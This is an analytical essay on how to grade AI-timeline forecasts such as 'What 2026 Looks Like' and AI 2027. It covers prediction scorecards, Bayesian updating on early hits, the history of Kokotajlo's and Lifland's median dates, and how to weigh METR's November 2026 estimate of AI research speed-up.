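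Scoring still takes judgment. One of the 80% forecasts was that AI would play a game like Pokémon at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May but needed about 112,000 steps, so people could disagree about whether the forecast came true.

Readers can also compare a model's inputs with later measurements. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reviews a 2020 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who estimated how much computation AGI would need and when companies would have it. Most of the assumptions that her contemporaries disputed have held up, but her date in the 2050s now looks about 20 years too late. One wrong growth rate can cause an error like this. If AGI needed a trillion times more effective compute, reaching that level would take 25 years if compute tripled each year, but 12 years if it grew tenfold each year.

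### The record of *What 2026 Looks Like*

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions from its chapters on 2022 to 2024. The grader scored each one from 0 to 2 for correctness and from 1 to 5 for difficulty, where 1 meant it was already common knowledge and 5 meant there was no trend to base it on.

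| Chapter | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| **Total** | **19** | **9** | **7** |

The totals for the last two columns are each one higher than the grader's, which contain an addition error. The share of predictions that were fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. All the wrong predictions went beyond the expert consensus at the time. Technical predictions were more accurate than predictions about society, and the story tended to underestimate AI's future capabilities.

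This is a good record, but the grading was quick. One person spent about an hour on it, relied mostly on intuition, and judged how difficult each prediction was after seeing how it turned out. Nobody graded a rival forecaster on the same list. The grader compared Kokotajlo only with Isaac Asimov. Kokotajlo averaged 1.43 points for correctness and Asimov 0.82, but Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average.

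Kokotajlo reviewed the whole story with Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had predicted that in 2025 companies would focus less on making models bigger and more on letting them work longer before answering, which is roughly what happened. He had also predicted that 2026 would be the year of the AI assistant. His biggest miss was on propaganda, where he had expected AI-driven persuasion and censorship to split the internet into separate ideological camps, each with its own technology. He had also expected new chip factories to open sooner than they did.

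Some predictions were right about the result but wrong about how it would happen. Kokotajlo thought AI agents would come from training language models to play games such as Diplomacy, but companies trained them on mathematics, coding and web research instead. Such a mistake does little harm to a forecast that agents will exist by 2025. It would matter more in the later chapters of AI 2027, where each AI system builds the next and the date of one step depends on how the previous one happened.

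When Collier asked how much this record should raise people's trust in AI 2027, Kokotajlo answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He thought AI 2027 might be harder to get right than the 2021 story because it covers more technological change, including an intelligence explosion, although it covers fewer years.

### How fast events have followed AI 2027

*Checking in on AI-2027* (October 2025) concluded that AI 2027's predictions for that August had come true a few weeks late. The scenario predicted that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, by mid-2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 82% at the end of September. A commenter objected that this score relied on running many attempts in parallel. Even if it counted, the commenter added, scores had risen by 12 points in six months, a third slower than the 15 points in five months that the scenario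 implied.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, judges the same prediction more harshly. It starts from 72% and uses a best score of 74.5%, for Claude Opus 4.1. The gain of 2.5 points, out of an expected 13, is 19% of the predicted pace, while the commenter's figures give 67%.

In their grading, published in February 2026, they estimate a pace for each of 15 numerical predictions. A pace of 1 means that events are moving as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast.

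| Prediction | In AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its American rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Overall, the authors put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. They averaged within categories and then across them so that the predictions about computing power, seven of the 15, would not dominate. Treating every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The choice of average affects the forecast date, because an event *m* months into the story should happen *m*/*p* months after April 2025 if progress continues at pace *p*. The story's superhuman coder arrives after 23 months, so it would arrive in July 2027 at a pace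 of 84% and in July 2028 at 58%, the lowest of the authors' averages.

At 65% of the story's pace, the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected computing power and staff to grow more slowly in future, which moved their estimate to mid-2028 to mid-2030. Slower progress than in the story was not surprising in itself, since Alexander had described the story at its launch as faster than about 80% of possible futures.

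The newsletter Second Thoughts argued that the average hid the most important number. AI's effect on the speed of AI research, which drives the whole takeoff, had a pace of only 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that this came mostly from a change in their estimate of where things had stood in April 2025. For example, suppose a scenario has AI's contribution to research output rising from 30% to 60%, but the forecasters later decide that it started at 10% and has now reached 35%. It has gained 25 percentage points out of an expected 30, a pace of 83%. Measured from the original 30%, it has gained only 5 points, a pace of 17%. Both figures are useful, because the 83% describes the trend and the 17% shows how far the world is behind the scenario.

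In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario again and found that progress was running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. Part of the improvement came from dropping older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. That is reasonable for estimating the current pace, but it removes one of the worst misses from the record. The largest miss in the new grading was public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey chosen to measure it. China had also not merged its AI projects into one national effort, which the scenario predicted for mid-2026. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Kokotajlo moved his date for it only one month earlier because of the new grading, so the grading influenced him much less than the model did.

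Predictions that don't give numbers are harder to grade. *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), an independent project, follows 53 predictions and in April 2026 counted 27 of them, or 51%, as confirmed, ahead or on track. Leaving out the 22 that were only emerging or not yet testable raises that share to 87%. Only four were rated "behind", although the tracker's author says most of the predictions about capabilities are running late.

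The author also thinks risks are arriving before the capabilities that were supposed to produce them. The main example is Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of previously unknown security flaws. The tracker matches this discovery to Agent-2 in early 2027, which makes it about a year early. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) instead compares the discovery to a passage in which Agent-1 becomes a good hacker in late 2025, which makes it a few months late.

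FutureSearch also found parallels in politics. In the story, people sympathetic to AI safety lose their positions at the leading company in 2027. In February 2026 the US defence secretary declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused the Pentagon's terms, and a federal judge later blocked the decision. This parallel is loose, because the story's event concerns staff inside a company and the real one concerned a whole company. Anyone looking for parallels this loose will find many. FutureSearch admits that it could not measure how accurate the story was, but it still moved its median forecast for the arrival of a superhuman coder from 2032 to 2031.

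### How much an early hit supports the later story

Like any observation that separates two rival stories, a correct prediction supports one view only if the other made it less likely. For someone who starts with even odds between a fast view and a slow one, the probability of the fast view after a correct prediction is

*f* / (*f* + *s*),

where *f* and *s* are the chances that the fast and slow views gave to what happened. If the fast view gave it 80% and the slow view 60%, the odds move only from 50% to 57%. If the slow view gave it 10%, they move to 89%.

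Most of AI 2027's predictions for 2025 are closer to the 57% case. One commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* thought even a hardcore sceptic's predictions for that year would probably not have been much further off. Another commenter, who doubts the later part of the scenario, had expected much the same as it describes until the start of 2027. Both sides accepted the trends behind the forecast of better coding agents and higher revenue.

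Correct predictions that are each weak evidence can add up, but misses count too. Suppose each of ten predictions has an 80% chance of coming true under the fast view and a 60% chance under the slow view. If all ten came true, the probability of the fast view would rise from 50% to 95%. If eight came true and two failed, it would rise to only 71%, because each miss is twice as likely under the slow view. These figures assume the ten results are independent, so they overstate the evidence if one cause produced most of the hits.

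The same reasoning applies to *What 2026 Looks Like*. Thane (2025) asked whether people who followed the field closely in 2021 would have found that story as unremarkable as well-informed people found AI 2027 in 2025. If so, its success shows that people who followed the field closely understood where AI was going, and is weaker evidence about Kokotajlo in particular. Some of those people doubted an intelligence explosion, so the story's early correct predictions can't show who is right about that.

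Second Thoughts suggested that the fast and slow views hardly differ in their predictions until AI can do virtually everything people can. Lifland disagreed. He expected useful evidence before then but worried that it would not change people's minds, because none of it would be decisive. He meant evidence such as a large speed-up of AI research, which the fast view depends on and many slower views do not expect.

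Such evidence should change a forecast less if the measurement might be wrong. Suppose a large speed-up has an 80% chance of occurring if the fast view is right and a 10% chance if the slow view is right. Investigators always report a speed-up when there is one, but they also report one 30% of the time when there isn't. A forecaster who started with even odds between the two views should then raise the fast view to 70% after a report of a speed-up, instead of the 89% that would be justified if investigators made no errors.

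### How Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians moved

The AI Futures Project has published a history of both men's forecasts and has continued it in later updates. The table lists the milestones separately, with the date of each forecast in brackets.

| Milestone | Forecaster | Medians | Stated reasons for the main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human–machine parity | Kokotajlo | About 2070 (2018) | Inferred later from a 30% chance by 2040 |
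| High-level machine intelligence | Kokotajlo | About 2050 (early 2020) | Inferred later from a 40% chance by 2040 |
| Point of no return | Kokotajlo | 2030 (Nov 2020) | None recorded |
| AGI | Kokotajlo | 2029 (Aug 2021), 2027 (Dec 2022), 2028 (Feb 2025), end of 2029 (Aug 2025), Dec 2030 (Jan 2026), about mid-2029 (Apr 2026) | None recorded for 2022; new models and slower progress in 2025; faster progress in coding in 2026 |
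| Transformative AI | Lifland | 2060 (2021), 2050 (Jul 2022) | He had underestimated progress on two benchmarks |
| AGI | Lifland | 2038 (Jan 2024), 2035 (mid-2024), 2032 (Dec 2024), 2031 (Apr 2025), 2033 (Jul 2025), 2035 (Nov 2025), about mid-2033 (Apr 2026) | Early model results and high RE-Bench scores in 2024; corrections to the model and METR's finding that AI slowed developers in mid-2025; a new model in late 2025; faster progress in coding in 2026 |
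| Automated Coder | Kokotajlo | Late 2029 (Jan 2026), mid-2028 (Apr 2026), Nov 2027 (Aug 2026) | Shorter doubling times and a lower threshold, then new methods based on uplift and revenue |
| Automated Coder | Lifland | 2032 (Jan 2026), mid-2030 (Apr 2026), Jan 2030 (Aug 2026) | Shorter doubling times and useful coding agents, then the new methods |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo | End of 2028 (Aug 2026), 2027 (Nov 2026) | Mainly METR's assessment of Anthropic |
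| Superhuman AI Researcher | Lifland | About 2030 (before Nov 2026), 2027 (Nov 2026) | Mainly METR's assessment of Anthropic |

In the rows for 2025 and 2026, AGI means a TED-AI. Earlier forecasts used the term more loosely. In November 2023, for example, Kokotajlo's forecast of 2027 was for when AI could do 99% of remote jobs.

The project's graph joins most of the AGI and earlier rows into one line for each man. On that line, Kokotajlo's median moves from 2050 to 2030 within 2020. But the 2050 forecast was for machines that match people, while the 2030 forecast was for the moment when people could no longer change the outcome, which might come years sooner. The published record doesn't show how much of the 20-year shift was a change of mind.

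### Why a receding date need not be a mistake

Critics often treat a forecast that keeps moving later as discredited. But suppose a forecaster thinks that AGI has a 20% chance of arriving in each year, if it has not arrived already. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after *t* years is 0.8^*t*, which falls to one half when

*t* = ln 0.5 / ln 0.8 = 3.1 years.

If a forecaster gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in each coming year, provided it hasn't already arrived, the median arrival date is always 3.1 years away. In January 2025 the median is early 2028. If 2025 passes without AGI, the median in January 2026 is early 2029. It moves a year later after every year without AGI, even though the forecaster has made no error.

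By contrast, this forecaster should expect no change, on average, in the probability for a fixed date. In January 2025 the forecaster gives AGI a 67% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, including a 20% chance of arriving within the first year. The probability rises to 100% if AGI arrives that year and falls to 59% if it doesn't. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, is the original 67% (0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 59%).

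A forecaster should not be able to predict which way their probability for a fixed date will move on average. Someone who says 30% for AGI by 2030 but expects to say 50% next year already has reason to say 50%. Outsiders can look for this fault by checking whether revisions keep going the same way. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved from about 2061 in 2016 to 2042 in 2024, getting earlier with each new survey. Different people answered each survey, but anyone who had noticed the pattern by 2023 could have guessed the direction of the next change.

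One steady rise in a forecast probability is weak evidence of a fault in the forecasting, because a run of real surprises can produce the same pattern. If a forecaster's revisions have no predictable drift, a forecast that starts at 10% has at most a 20% chance of ever reaching 50%, since a higher chance would put the expected later forecast above 10%. One rise of that size is unusual but possible, but several on unrelated questions would be hard to explain by luck.

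Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved later during 2025, by much more than a year without AGI can explain. In January 2025 his median was 2027, about two and a half years away if that means the middle of the year. In January 2026 it was nearly five years away. If the yearly chance of AGI were constant, the wait would have stayed the same and the median date would have moved by only one year. The rest of the change came from better models and somewhat slower progress than he had expected.

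FutureSearch observed that the AI 2027 forecasters drifted towards its own later dates during 2025 and then "snapped back" in early 2026. This reversal is evidence against a steady drift, which would make their revisions predictable. But revisions that usually reversed would also be predictable, and would suggest that a forecaster was overreacting to the latest news. The two men's record is too short to show whether their revisions follow either pattern, especially as they share a model and often revise together.

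### The surprise of November 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.7, and it was the hardest test so far of the group's probabilities. Even under the most aggressive version of the group's model, the chance of a speed-up that large was less than 4%. Lifland and colleagues calculated that this acceleration was five months ahead of AI 2027, although three months earlier they had judged overall progress to be behind the scenario.

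The five-month lead concerns only the speed-up from AI, and it depends on how we convert between two measures. AI 2027 gives AI's effect on algorithmic progress, while the 1.7 figure covers all progress. Under the rough assumption used earlier, that algorithms account for 70% of normal progress, an overall pace of 1.7 times normal requires algorithms to improve twice as fast as normal. The story reaches that point around the end of 2026, which would reduce the lead to a month or two. METR's lower estimate implies an overall pace of 1.2 times normal, and the same conversion would put the world most of a year behind the story.

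When forecasters see a result they had given a 4% chance, their model may be right and the result due to chance, their model may be wrong, or the measurement may be too high. Chance deserves some weight, because a well-calibrated forecaster who makes 20 independent predictions at 4% has a 56% chance of seeing at least one come true. But this prediction was about the main quantity in the group's forecast, so they can't treat it as one of many minor predictions.

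The next table uses invented numbers to compare the three explanations. In both columns, the chance before November that the model was badly wrong is 20%, a better model would have given the acceleration a 30% chance, and METR would report a real acceleration 60% of the time. The columns differ in how often METR would report an acceleration that isn't real.

| Explanation | False report 10% of the time | False report 3% of the time |
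|---|---|---|
| The model was right and the unlikely happened | 13% | 23% |
| The model was wrong | 25% | 44% |
| The measurement is too high | 62% | 33% |

A surprising measurement should overturn a forecast only if it is very reliable. The redactions in METR's report matter because they prevent outsiders from judging its reliability. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to know exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Cotra, who now works at METR, agreed that the debate urgently needs much more and better evidence. The slower growth at OpenAI described earlier is another reason for doubt.

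Other forecasters had also expected less. Zvi writes that METR's own team had not foreseen a substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. A surprise shared this widely could come from an assumption that most of them held or from a faulty measurement, but is unlikely to come from a quirk in one group's equations. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5. This makes a large overestimate by METR somewhat less likely, though both figures rely on Anthropic's data.

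If the model was wrong, one likely reason is its estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the model, gave later dates than the old one partly because it lowered that estimate. METR's figures suggest that the group lowered it too far.

In August, Lifland had also added time to the model's dates to allow for unknown mistakes. He had done the same in 2025, and later thought that adjustment had moved his forecast in the right direction. The model's next large error was probably in the opposite direction. The earlier success had shown that models can be wrong, but it was poor evidence about the direction of the next error.

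A forecaster who is unsure about the measurement can mix the old forecast with the new one. Suppose a SAR by the end of 2027 has an 80% chance if METR's figure is right and a 30% chance if it is too high. The combined chance is about 63% with the weights in the right-hand column of the table and 49% with those on the left. So two people who disagree only about how often such a report would be wrong can differ on whether a SAR by then is more likely than not.

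The November forecasts can be scored in just over a year. Suppose one forecaster gives a SAR in 2027 a 60% chance and another gives it 10%. If none arrives, someone who had trusted them equally should reduce the weight they give the first forecaster from 50% to 31%. However, the group's forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so they couldn't be scored if there were a long pause. The forecasters would have to say in advance how much of a slowdown counts, to prevent a later argument about whether a pause was long enough.
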